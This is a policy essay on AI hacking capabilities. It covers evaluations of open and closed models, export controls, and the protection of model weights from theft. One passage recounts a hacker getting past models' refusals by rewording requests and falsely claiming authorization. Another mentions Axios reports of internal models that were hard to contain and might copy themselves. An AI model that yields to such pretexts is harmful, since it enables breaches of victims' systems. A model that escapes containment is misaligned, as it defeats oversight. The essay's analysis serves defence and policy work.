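| GPT-5 | Closed | 65.6 | 73.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Closed | 66.7 | 46.9 |
| gpt-oss | Open | 42.2 | 49.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Open | 50.5 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Open | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | Open | 36.0 | 35.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Open | 26.7 | 16.7 |

These figures allow a rough version of two of NTIA's comparisons. Kimi K2 Thinking scored well below the closed GPT-5 on both tests. Compared with gpt-oss, an open model that was already public, it scored about 8 points higher on CVE-Bench and 9.5 points lower on Cybench. So whether its release gave attackers anything new depends on which test is closer to what they do. On Cybench, gpt-oss also scored slightly higher than the closed Opus 4.

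In 2026, CAISI switched to other tests. It gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a set of difficult capture-the-flag challenges from a practice pool run by Arizona State University (CAISI, 2026). Based on part of the set, CAISI estimated the model's score at 32%. That was level with GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, and behind Claude Opus 4.6 (46%) and GPT-5.5 (71%).

CAISI also measured the lag that NTIA had called the policymaking runway, or something close to it. It put V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models across five subjects, one of which was cyber. The method comes from the marking of school exams. Each model gets an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and the chance that the model solves the task depends only on the difference between them:

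chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a gap of 460 points, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12 or 13 times V4 Pro's. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4 Pro should succeed only about 7% of the time.

DeepSeek's own benchmark results made V4 Pro look as good as American models that were only two months old. CAISI's estimate is more credible than DeepSeek's because CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that are not public. But CAISI has a political interest in the answer. When Lutnick announced the first DeepSeek results, he said they made clear that "American AI dominates".

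A model's lag in hacking ability can also be shorter than its overall lag. CAISI (2026) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was similar in general ability to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, but similar in cyber ability to Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. Officials who used the general lag to plan for cyber risk would have overestimated the time they had by two months.

Kimi K3 was the opposite case, as shown by its failure to build any exploit of the most serious kind. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a simulated company network. NIST reports that it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models did so in six and seven out of ten.

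CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 followed on September 17, 2026, according to Fasano and colleagues.

### Faster tests

CAISI has become much quicker.

| Open model | Release | CAISI's result | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | September 30, 2025 | About 8 months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 6, 2025 | December 12, 2025 | 36 days |
| GLM-5.2 | June 16, 2026 | July 8, 2026 | 22 days |
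| Kimi K3 | July 27, 2026 (weights) | July 23, 2026 | 4 days before release |
| GLM-5.3 | Late August 2026 (weights) | September 17, 2026 | About 3 weeks |

The first row is a little unfair, since the White House didn't ask for evaluations of Chinese models until July 2025. Even so, a three-week test takes up only a small part of a four-to-seven-month lag. Officials who wanted to act before an open model caught up would now spend most of that time deciding what to do and putting a rule into force.

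The Kimi K3 result came before the weights were released because Moonshot first launched the model as a hosted service. But the hosting arrangement also limited what CAISI and AISI could run, and they based the model's overall cyber score on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, all about flaws in the part of Google Chrome that runs JavaScript.

The evaluations show that the government has technical staff who can build and run serious tests, with some help from Britain. But NTIA had also wanted social scientists and lawyers, because a model's effects depend on who uses it and how. CAISI has started to measure use. It reported that in each model's first month, people downloaded Kimi K2 Thinking only a tenth as often as DeepSeek R1 and less than a twentieth as often as gpt-oss. However, download counts don't show what people do with a model, and one download can serve many users.

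### Scores without a threshold

NTIA had wanted a threshold for each indicator of risk. CAISI's announcements about the DeepSeek and Kimi models contain scores, comparisons and warnings, but no score at which the government would consider restricting open weights. Another agency may have set such a threshold, possibly a classified one. Officials could use a secret threshold, but developers could not plan around it and outsiders could not check whether officials followed it.

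Kimi K3 shows how much depends on the choice. These are three thresholds that officials might reasonably have picked, applied to CAISI and AISI's results:

| Possible threshold | Kimi K3's result | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|
| Completes the simulated company attack at least once in ten tries | 1 in 10 | Yes |
| Does clearly better than the best earlier open model | Step 17 against step 11 for GLM-5.2 | Yes |
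| Builds an exploit that runs any code on the target | 0 of 41 | No |

Officials would have had to consider asking for a delay under the first or second threshold, but could have ignored the release under the third. An attacker who had been using GLM-5.2 could now download something better, whatever OpenAI and Anthropic had in their data centers. NIST's summary that the result was "significantly below" the best models is correct and sounds reassuring, but distance from the frontier is the wrong comparison for deciding about a release.

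The second threshold is the closest of the three to NTIA's marginal-risk test, but it is also the most affected by the rising baseline. The first doesn't have this problem, but one success in ten attempts on a network with no active defenders is weak evidence of real danger. A sensible rule might require a model to cross two of the three thresholds.

A threshold would also be of limited use without a legal way to act on it. NTIA had left that question to others. Two years later, the Jamestown Foundation wrote of "the absence of any U.S. legal tools for regulating published weights" and argued that China's support for open models took advantage of that gap.

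### The export controls of June 2026

Commerce did use export-control law in June 2026, but on closed models. It imposed the license requirement that led Anthropic to shut off Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Commerce acted because of the models' hacking capabilities, according to *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. Anthropic restored both models on July 1, after Commerce withdrew the controls.

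The most severe option on NTIA's list was to keep a model from the public entirely, even through an API. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were withheld in this way for 18 days. NTIA had seen this option as a last resort that officials would consider after gathering evidence and comparing it with a threshold.

The episode was part of a wider change. An executive order from the same month called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The order said it did not create a licensing requirement, but an October 2026 Lawfare article describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

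Early access to closed models is the part of the June policy closest to the 2024 advice, because it gives officials up to a month of extra warning.

The controls were stricter on closed models than on open ones. NTIA had warned against the opposite, harsher rules for open models than for similar closed ones. Anthropic needed a license to serve Mythos 5 to a customer in Canada, even though it could refuse requests and close accounts. Z.ai could publish GLM-5.3 in August without US approval. Mythos 5 was considerably better at turning flaws into working exploits, which was some reason to treat the two models differently. But the main reason for the difference was that Commerce had the means to restrict Mythos 5 and not GLM-5.3.

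Companies that sell open or foreign models quickly used the episode to promote them. Lawfare reports that Japan's Sakana AI advertised its Fugu Ultra model as free of the risk of export controls. Palantir, an American defense contractor, urged customers around the world to use open models so that no government could cut them off. These sales pitches don't show how many customers switched, but they appeal to an advantage of open weights that NTIA had recognized, which is that no one can take the model back.

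### Whether to ban Chinese open models

In the summer of 2026, some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models. Technology companies responded on July 24 with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which compares open weights to the open-source software that runs most of the internet and many military systems. Some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Anthropic replied that it had never advocated one, and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

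The qualification about dangerous capabilities is important because it is roughly where NTIA had left the matter. The letter and the reply were both about a ban on Chinese models, and neither a ban nor its rejection would settle what officials should do when an open model from any country becomes dangerous. In September, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) complained that this question had received "surprisingly little attention" and called for the government to make safer American open models a national priority. In November, *Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, 2026) was still asking what a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it.

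Meanwhile, China was discussing its own restrictions. According to CNAS (2026), its Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July to discuss limiting foreigners' access to their best models, including by barring public release. In August, the Jamestown Foundation described an emerging tiered system in which developers could freely publish models with basic capabilities, the most advanced models would need a security review, and the most sensitive would stay inside China. In October, Beijing announced draft export controls, which CNAS saw as a possible turn away from China's long support for open weights.

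A system like this would be closer to what NTIA described in 2024 than anything the United States has adopted for open models. It would base restrictions on what a model can do and leave other models unrestricted. It is unclear how far Beijing will go. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, after the draft came out, and that model performed about as well as Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. If Beijing blocks the release of the most capable models' weights, American officials will get the restriction they had no legal means to impose, though on terms that suit China.

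### Congress

On November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese open models. The committees spent seven months on it and obtained documents from three American companies that use such models: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

The two congressional committees' first finding is that American businesses use Chinese open models widely, but that "much of that use is hard to track". NTIA had listed the number of people and organizations using a model among the things officials should watch. More than two years later, the committees were still asking the government to start tracking this, in a set of recommendations headed "Know What Is Running".

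Unlike NTIA, the chairmen worry mainly about the risk to companies that use Chinese models, and they give less space to the marginal risk from attackers. They compare the models to Huawei's telecom equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later set aside $5 billion to remove. A model is harder to remove than a radio mast, since companies can alter it, rename it and build it into other products.

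Where the chairmen do discuss attackers, their example is GLM-5.3. They write that anyone can strip its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, and that no one can assume any longer that Chinese models are "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. They have a point, but the change is smaller than it sounds. GLM-5.3 came nearly five months after Mythos Preview, the model the chairmen compare it to, which is within the range AISI estimated in July.

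The committee recommends building American alternatives, sharing information about threats, strengthening defenses and punishing companies that copy American models. According to The Record, it also wants to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. These measures would protect American users from the models they run. A hacker abroad could still download GLM-5.3 and use it against them, so stronger defenses are the only recommendation that would do much to reduce the cyber risk NTIA described.

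Members of Congress have also proposed broader laws. Transformer reported in December 2026 that the three main proposals would all let the government block dangerous models, but Congress had passed none of them. Even if one becomes law, the government could do little to block weights published in China.

The committee's most useful evidence on cyber risk may be a case from South Korea. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions within days. According to public reports cited by the chairmen, the attacker used a free Chinese security-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. It is not clear that the attack depended on open weights, since DeepSeek also sells access to its models through an API.

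CAISI had spent a year reporting how far DeepSeek's models were behind American ones, but the banks' attacker evidently didn't need the best model. Officials can test what an attacker could do with a new model, but they can't learn which models attackers use unless someone investigates break-ins and publishes the findings. NTIA had suggested using "societal indicators", such as how widely people adopt a system, alongside technical ones. For hacking, an obvious indicator would be the number of attacks in which each model was used.

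## What does the report's reasoning imply for protecting closed weights from theft?

An attacker may also have an unreleased model because someone stole the weights from the company that built it. The NTIA report makes no recommendation about preventing such theft. Its main text does not discuss the subject, and only three of its 286 endnotes mention it.

### What NTIA wrote about stolen and leaked weights

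Endnote 18 supports a sentence about people who remove the safeguards from open models and share the altered versions. One of its sources is a news article about the leak of Meta's LLaMA. Meta had been giving the weights to approved researchers, and in March 2023 somebody posted them online for anyone to download. NTIA described giving weights to vetted researchers as one of the arrangements between fully open and fully closed, but did not mention that this arrangement had failed with LLaMA.

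In endnote 60, NTIA suggested that attackers could use open models against closed ones, for instance by generating prompts that make a closed model output its weights. The paper it cited is about extracting training data, not weights. A model may repeat text it has memorized, but its answers don't ordinarily reveal its weights.

Endnote 216 quotes Microsoft, which listed a state's "intentional exfiltration" of an advanced model among the risks that might occur despite precautions. NTIA used the quotation to illustrate how uncertain AI's harms are, and did not discuss it further.

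Another endnote shows how little NTIA was thinking about weight theft. Section 4.2 of Biden's order required developers of the most powerful models to report both their safety tests and how they protected their weights. NTIA cited that section as a useful source of evidence but mentioned only the tests.

The omission is understandable, because Biden had asked about widely available weights. NTIA defined an open model as one whose weights have been "released openly to the public", so a model that one group has quietly stolen is still closed. A leak like LLaMA's is harder to classify, because the public has the weights but the developer never meant to publish them.

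NTIA's reasoning still has implications for theft, though NTIA did not draw them itself. Most directly, its plan works only if closed weights stay closed. Officials are supposed to spot a danger in closed models and use the months before open models catch up. Someone who steals a closed model's weights gets the dangerous capability immediately. If nobody notices the theft, officials who compare open and closed models will still believe they have five months, although at least one attacker already has the better model.

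In the report's chapter on geopolitics, NTIA worried that rival countries could build on American open weights and so avoid much of the computing that US chip controls were meant to deny them. This reasoning also implies that stealing closed weights would have the same effect, and probably a larger one, because the best closed models are more capable than the best open ones.

### What a thief gains over the next-best option

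NTIA's three conditions compare an open model with closed models, with other technology, and with open models already released. For theft, the equivalent is to compare the stolen model with what the thief would otherwise have used, which could be the same model through the developer's service, the best open model, or the thief's own skills and tools. The marginal risk is how much more the thief can do with the stolen weights than with the best of these alternatives.

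The table uses invented numbers for how many of 100 targets an attacker could breach.

| Attacker | Own skills and tools | Hosted closed model | Best open model | Stolen weights | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal gang | 5 | 20 | 25 | 60 | 35 |
| State hacking agency | 40 | 50 | 55 | 80 | 25 |
| The same gang, after an equally good open model appears | 5 | 20 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

The state agency gains less from the weights because it is already good at hacking. It may still do more damage, since it can attack many more targets and afford the hardware to do so.

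The last row is consistent with RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the standard study of the subject. RAND sees no value in guarding particular copies of a model once its developer has published it. The same reasoning applies to a closed model that is no better than an open one. Its owner may have commercial reasons to protect it, but stealing it would add little to a thief's ability to hack.

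The figure for the hosted model depends on the developer's safeguards. If those safeguards were so weak that the gang could breach 55 targets through the ordinary service, stealing the weights would add only 5. Poor safeguards are not a reason for a company to have less security, because the two kinds of protection depend on each other. As a developer gets better at refusing attackers and closing their accounts, attackers have more reason to steal the model.

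Thieves also have more reason to steal a model that the developer hasn't released. There is no hosted version for them to use instead, so the stolen model would be a larger improvement over the older, weaker models otherwise available to them.

To run a stolen model, RAND says, a thief would still need computing power and the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. It considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, and thinks a thief might be able to infer it from them. It put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. For training, it cites estimates of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. These figures are from 2024, and the largest models now need expensive hardware even to run, but stealing one still saves nearly all the cost of creating it.

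### How theft differs from release

A developer has no more control over a stolen copy of its weights than over a released one. It can still monitor and restrict its own service, but not the thief's copy. If the state-linked hackers whom OpenAI cut off in 2024 had stolen the weights, they could have kept using the model unobserved.

In other respects, the two are very different.

| | Open release | Theft by one group | Leak to the public |
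|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the model | Anyone with the hardware | The thief and anyone the thief shares it with | Anyone with the hardware |
| Do defenders and researchers benefit? | Yes | No | Some do, if they are willing to use leaked weights |
| Do others know it happened? | Yes | Perhaps not | Usually |

Theft by a single thief is less dangerous than a public release in one way, since most criminals still lack the model. But the thief can sell the weights or post them online, and the developer can't prevent that. A theft can therefore become a public leak months later, when the thief chooses.

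A theft of weights is worse for defenders if it stays secret. Giving software makers early access to a model, as Anthropic's program for Mythos Preview does, helps only while attackers have nothing comparable. If somebody steals the weights in the first week, attackers can start searching for flaws almost as early as the software makers. Software makers who don't know about the theft may set their schedules as if they had months, whereas after an open release they would at least know to hurry.

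The most important policy difference between restricting open weights and protecting closed ones is how much society gives up. NTIA wrote that limits on access to models "should require significant evidence of risk" because they would burden everyone who builds on open weights. Securing weights that the developer never intended to publish imposes hardly any such burden, because the public loses nothing it had, and a hospital that runs an open model can keep using it.

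NTIA's reason for demanding strong evidence before restricting open models therefore mostly doesn't apply to protecting closed weights from theft. A government could follow NTIA's reasoning and leave open weights unrestricted, yet still ask, on much weaker evidence, that developers guard closed ones.

Protecting weights from theft also keeps options open, which was one of NTIA's main aims. A developer that keeps its weights safe this year can still publish them next year if they prove harmless, but nobody can recover weights that a thief has copied. In 2024, NTIA used this aim to argue against an early restriction. It is a better argument for preventing theft, because good security rules out few later choices.

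Strict security for closed weights conflicts with NTIA's advice in one way. NTIA wanted independent researchers to have access to certain closed models so that they could check what developers say about them. Some of that research requires the weights themselves, and every additional person with a copy is another possible source of a leak, as happened to Meta. Researchers can do some of this work on the developer's own machines without taking a copy away, but strict security would probably still make outside scrutiny slower and rarer.

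### How quickly a stolen model loses its value

In AISI's tests, open models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones at hacking. A stolen closed model's advantage over open models is therefore temporary, and it is shorter the later the model is stolen.

Let g be the lead of a newly released closed model over the best open one, measured as the extra targets a thief could breach each month. Suppose that open models close this lead evenly over six months. A thief who steals the model on the day of release starts with an advantage of g and ends with none, so the average is g/2 over six months, or 3g in total. A thief who waits until month 3 starts with g/2 and has only three months left, which gives 0.75g. For a theft s months after release, the total is

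advantage = g × (6 − s)² / 12

With the gang's margin of 35 from the earlier table, and 100 new targets to attack each month, the results are:

| Month of theft | Total advantage | Share of the maximum | Extra breaches if g = 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3g | 100% | 105 |
| 1 | 2.08g | 69% | 73 |
| 2 | 1.33g | 44% | 47 |
| 3 | 0.75g | 25% | 26 |
| 4 | 0.33g | 11% | 12 |
| 5 | 0.08g | 3% | 3 |

Delaying a theft by three months halves the time the thief has but removes three quarters of the advantage, because the remaining months are also the least valuable. A developer's security can therefore be worth having even if it only delays a theft.

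The months before release matter even more. Suppose the developer finishes a model two months before releasing it, and its lead over open models is at least g throughout. A thief who takes it on the first day gains at least 2g before the release and 3g after it, or 5g in total.

Repeated theft is worse still. If the developer releases a new model every three months and an intruder with lasting access copies each one, the lead falls from g to g/2 and then returns to g, so it never runs out. That adds up to 2.25g every three months, or 9g a year, three times the total from a single theft. Finding and removing an intruder can therefore matter more than preventing the theft of any one model.

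The assumption of steady decline is convenient but not very realistic, because open models improve in jumps. If no better open model appeared for six months and then one matched the stolen model completely, a theft at release would be worth 6g and a theft at month 3 would be worth 3g, which is half as much rather than the quarter that steady decline gives. Events in 2026 fell between these two patterns. GLM-5.3 caught up with the best closed models at finding flaws less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but it remained well behind at exploiting them.

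The calculation also leaves out what a thief could learn from the weights. According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), access to weights can reveal some of the techniques behind a model. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. On that trend, a rival developer that learned eight months' worth of improvements could train an equally good model with half the computing power. The rival could also use the techniques in its next models, so the advantage could outlast the stolen model. The techniques would mainly help a state or company that trains its own models, and would be of little use to a ransomware gang.

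### Is secrecy pointless if open models catch up?

Uren (2026) makes the best argument against spending heavily on weight security, although he was not writing about theft. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, he argued on June 26, 2026, while US export controls were keeping Mythos 5 off the market, that trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors was "an unwinnable battle". He wanted governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as good as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. He thought they should worry less about safeguards and export bans and more about securing their own and businesses' systems.

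His evidence included an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, an open model from January 2026. On structured security tasks, the model was competitive with closed models only one or two months older, but it was worse at finding and exploiting flaws.

He also described a hacker whose working files were obtained by OALABS Research, a malware analysis group. The hacker had used two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. He was not very skilled, and had edited his résumé on the server he used for the attacks. The models' safeguards barely slowed him down. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he reworded the request, insisted he was authorized to do the work, and got what he wanted. Uren thought the hacker could by then have done the same with Qwen 3.6, an open model, running on his own machine.

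If attackers like this one can do their work with open models, and with closed models they have lied to, stealing a model would add almost nothing, because both alternatives in the earlier table are nearly as good as the stolen weights. Someone could reasonably extend Uren's argument to say that a company that spends heavily on guarding its weights is protecting capabilities the public will have in six months anyway.

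This is partly right, and Uren's forecast was also mostly accurate. The open model Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks about five months later, though few people could run so large a model on a desktop computer.

But the hacker in Uren's example is a poor guide to the risk of theft, because he didn't need a better model and probably couldn't have stolen one. A group that could break into a leading AI company would be far more capable, and would presumably go after harder targets than his 14 companies. Uren limited his claim to "straightforward, workaday hacking" and conceded that open models still lagged at finding and exploiting flaws, which is where a stolen model would help such a group most.

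Closed models also keep improving, and by the time an open model had matched Mythos 5, newer closed models were ahead again. On December 1, 2026, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which describes tests of two OpenAI models on the hardest simulated company network it had built. Both models took over the network, without human help, in every run they completed. The network was hardened, and its designers had not deliberately planted a way in, so the models had to do original security research. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. No model had beaten even AISI's small, weakly defended test network until Mythos Preview did in April.

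The tests suggest what a thief would have gained in December 2026. AISI ran the models with their safeguards switched off. OpenAI doesn't offer this to ordinary customers, but a thief could do it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI tested a week later, did not complete the institute's hardest range. A thief with GPT-6.2 Astra could therefore probably have broken into some well-protected networks that no one using an open model could.

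Real networks might be harder to attack than the simulated one, which nobody was defending. An error in the setup also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, and the $168 applies only if someone else has already bought the hardware. But these caveats apply to most tests of this kind, and they don't explain why the newest models succeeded every time while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

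Unreleased closed models may be even further ahead of open models than public ones are. Axios reported on November 24, 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely. Axios did not say how many months ahead these models were, and outsiders can't check. If the article is correct, comparing open models with public closed ones understates how capable a stolen model could be. Axios also reported that employees were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would keep the models from ordinary criminals, but it would make theft more tempting because outsiders would have no other way to get them.

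According to Axios, these internal models had also been hard to contain or control in tests. A thief would presumably have more trouble controlling one than its developer, and might take fewer precautions. In an endnote, NTIA had treated the danger of an AI system escaping human control, for instance by copying itself, as still speculative. A developer that struggles to contain a model now has a second reason to guard its weights, because security that stops people from copying them may also help stop the model from copying itself.

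Part of the objection still stands, because secrecy cannot be the whole defense. Every stolen model would eventually have had a free equivalent, so the systems under attack need to improve regardless. But Uren's own remedy, tightening cybersecurity across government and business, takes time, and he called it "a heavy lift". If attackers go a few more months without the best tools, defenders have more time to finish that work.

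### How much protection is worth paying for?

RAND studied this problem by interviewing 32 experts, including six government specialists in information security and 14 senior staff from leading AI companies. With their help, it sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and skill. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study, the classes range from opportunistic criminals to the best-funded state operations. RAND then defined five security levels, each meant to stop one class of attacker:

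- level 1 stops amateurs;
- level 2 stops professional hackers who try their luck against many targets;
- level 3 stops organized cybercrime groups and most disloyal employees;
- level 4 stops the routine operations of leading state hacking agencies;
- level 5 stops a leading state that has made the theft a top priority.

The levels give companies and officials a common vocabulary. An auditor can check a company's claim to have reached level 3, so outsiders learn more from it than from a claim that the company's security is excellent. RAND thought this mattered because one security team's mistaken view of the threat could have consequences far beyond its own company.

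Companies rarely publish their level. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading developers were finishing level 2 and moving toward level 3, and that the most advanced might have started on parts of level 4. If this one person's guess is roughly right, a determined state could probably steal the weights of most leading models.

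Weights are in some ways easier to protect than other secrets. They can take up terabytes, so a company has a fair chance of noticing when someone tries to move them. Most employees need to use the model but not copy it, so the company can give them an interface that doesn't expose the weights. According to RAND, the main difficulty is that a commercial model has to be available online around the clock, which limits how far a company can isolate it. An unreleased model doesn't serve the public, so its developer could isolate it more thoroughly. The models whose theft would matter most may therefore also be the easiest to isolate, although the developer's own researchers would still need to use them.

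The burden of security rises steeply at the upper levels. The best recent description comes from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who applied the five levels to know-how. They found that the first two levels amounted to ordinary good practice and imposed little burden. Level 3 required more, such as programs to detect disloyal employees, but a normal company could probably still manage it. Levels 4 and 5 could change how the whole organization works, with isolated facilities, government-style vetting of staff, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Some of these measures might be impossible without the government's help. Protecting weights should disrupt daily work less, since weights sit on a limited number of servers while know-how is in people's heads and conversations, but the burden probably rises in a similar way.

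A developer can use marginal risk to set a security budget, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that each extra breach costs its victims $1 million, and that better security would cut the chance of a theft on release day from 20% to 5%. With the earlier figure of 105 extra breaches, the better security would prevent an average of 0.15 × 105 × $1 million, or about $16 million in harm. If the intruder would otherwise have stayed for a year and copied every new model, the figure rises to about $47 million. For a single theft three months after release, it falls to about $4 million. The same measures could therefore be worth their price for a new model but not for an old one.

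Companies may not spend this much voluntarily. A developer has commercial reasons to protect an expensive model from competitors, but most of the $16 million in the example falls on hospitals, banks and other victims who have no say in the company's security budget. This is an argument for some public requirement or support, and it doesn't depend on restricting anyone's use of open models.

Combining RAND's levels with NTIA's test suggests roughly the following policy. Neither organization proposed it.

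| Model | Lead over open models in hacking | Reasonable protection |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model no better than the best open one | None | Levels 1 and 2, mainly for commercial reasons |
| Closed model several months after release | Small and shrinking | Level 3 |
| New closed model with a clear lead | Large | Level 3 at once, and level 4 as soon as possible |
| Unreleased model far ahead of all others | Largest | Level 4, and level 5 if achievable |

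Level 3 is the easiest to justify. An ordinary company can reach it, and it protects against criminals, who could gain a lot from a model with a clear lead. Level 5 is a harder decision. The states it is meant to stop already have skilled hackers, so a stolen model may add less to what they can do against any one target. But they are also the thieves most able to run the largest models, learn from the techniques inside them and steal again. Level 5's severe limits on staff could also slow the developer's work, including its safety research.

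A company cannot wait for proof of danger before it starts protecting its weights, because secure buildings and vetted staff take years to arrange. In 2024, RAND urged developers to begin investing immediately, and to invest much more than they then seemed likely to. Sella Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND study, told VentureBeat in *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* that it was plausible models would have significant importance for national security "within two years". Nevo's example was biological weapons, but the US government restricted a model in June 2026 because of its hacking ability.

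### A rule that followed this reasoning

The US government briefly had a regulation that treated open and closed weights in much this way. In January 2025, days before Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. Most of it concerned exports of advanced chips, but it also controlled exports of model weights for the first time. Companies would need a license to send the weights of certain closed models abroad, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and some allied countries.

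The control covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ (100 trillion trillion) computing operations. It did not apply to published weights, or to closed models less powerful than the best open one, even if their training had reached the threshold.

This last exemption is close to NTIA's third condition written into law. If anyone can download a better model, controlling the weaker one protects nobody. The exemption would also have kept the rule up to date by releasing more closed models from control as open models improved. The usual complaint about a rising baseline is weaker here, because the theft of a closed model that has fallen below the baseline doesn't add to the total risk. Attackers already have an equivalent.

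The rule would have been harder to apply to hacking. The amount of computing used in training is only an indirect sign of hacking ability, and "less powerful" is ambiguous when models have different strengths. Kimi K3, for example, was much closer to the best closed models in general ability than in writing exploits. A closed model could be slightly weaker than Kimi K3 overall and still write far better exploits. For the exemption to follow NTIA's reasoning, officials would have to compare models on the dangerous ability itself.

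An export rule also cannot stop theft, because thieves will ignore the license requirement. It can only influence where companies keep their weights and whom they trust with them. This helps somewhat, because a copy in a poorly guarded foreign data center is easier to steal, but protection still depends on the security around each copy.

The weight controls never took full effect. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. These objections were mainly about the chip controls and the ranking of countries, and did not address whether the government should treat the weights of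 the most capable closed models differently from weights that anyone can download.
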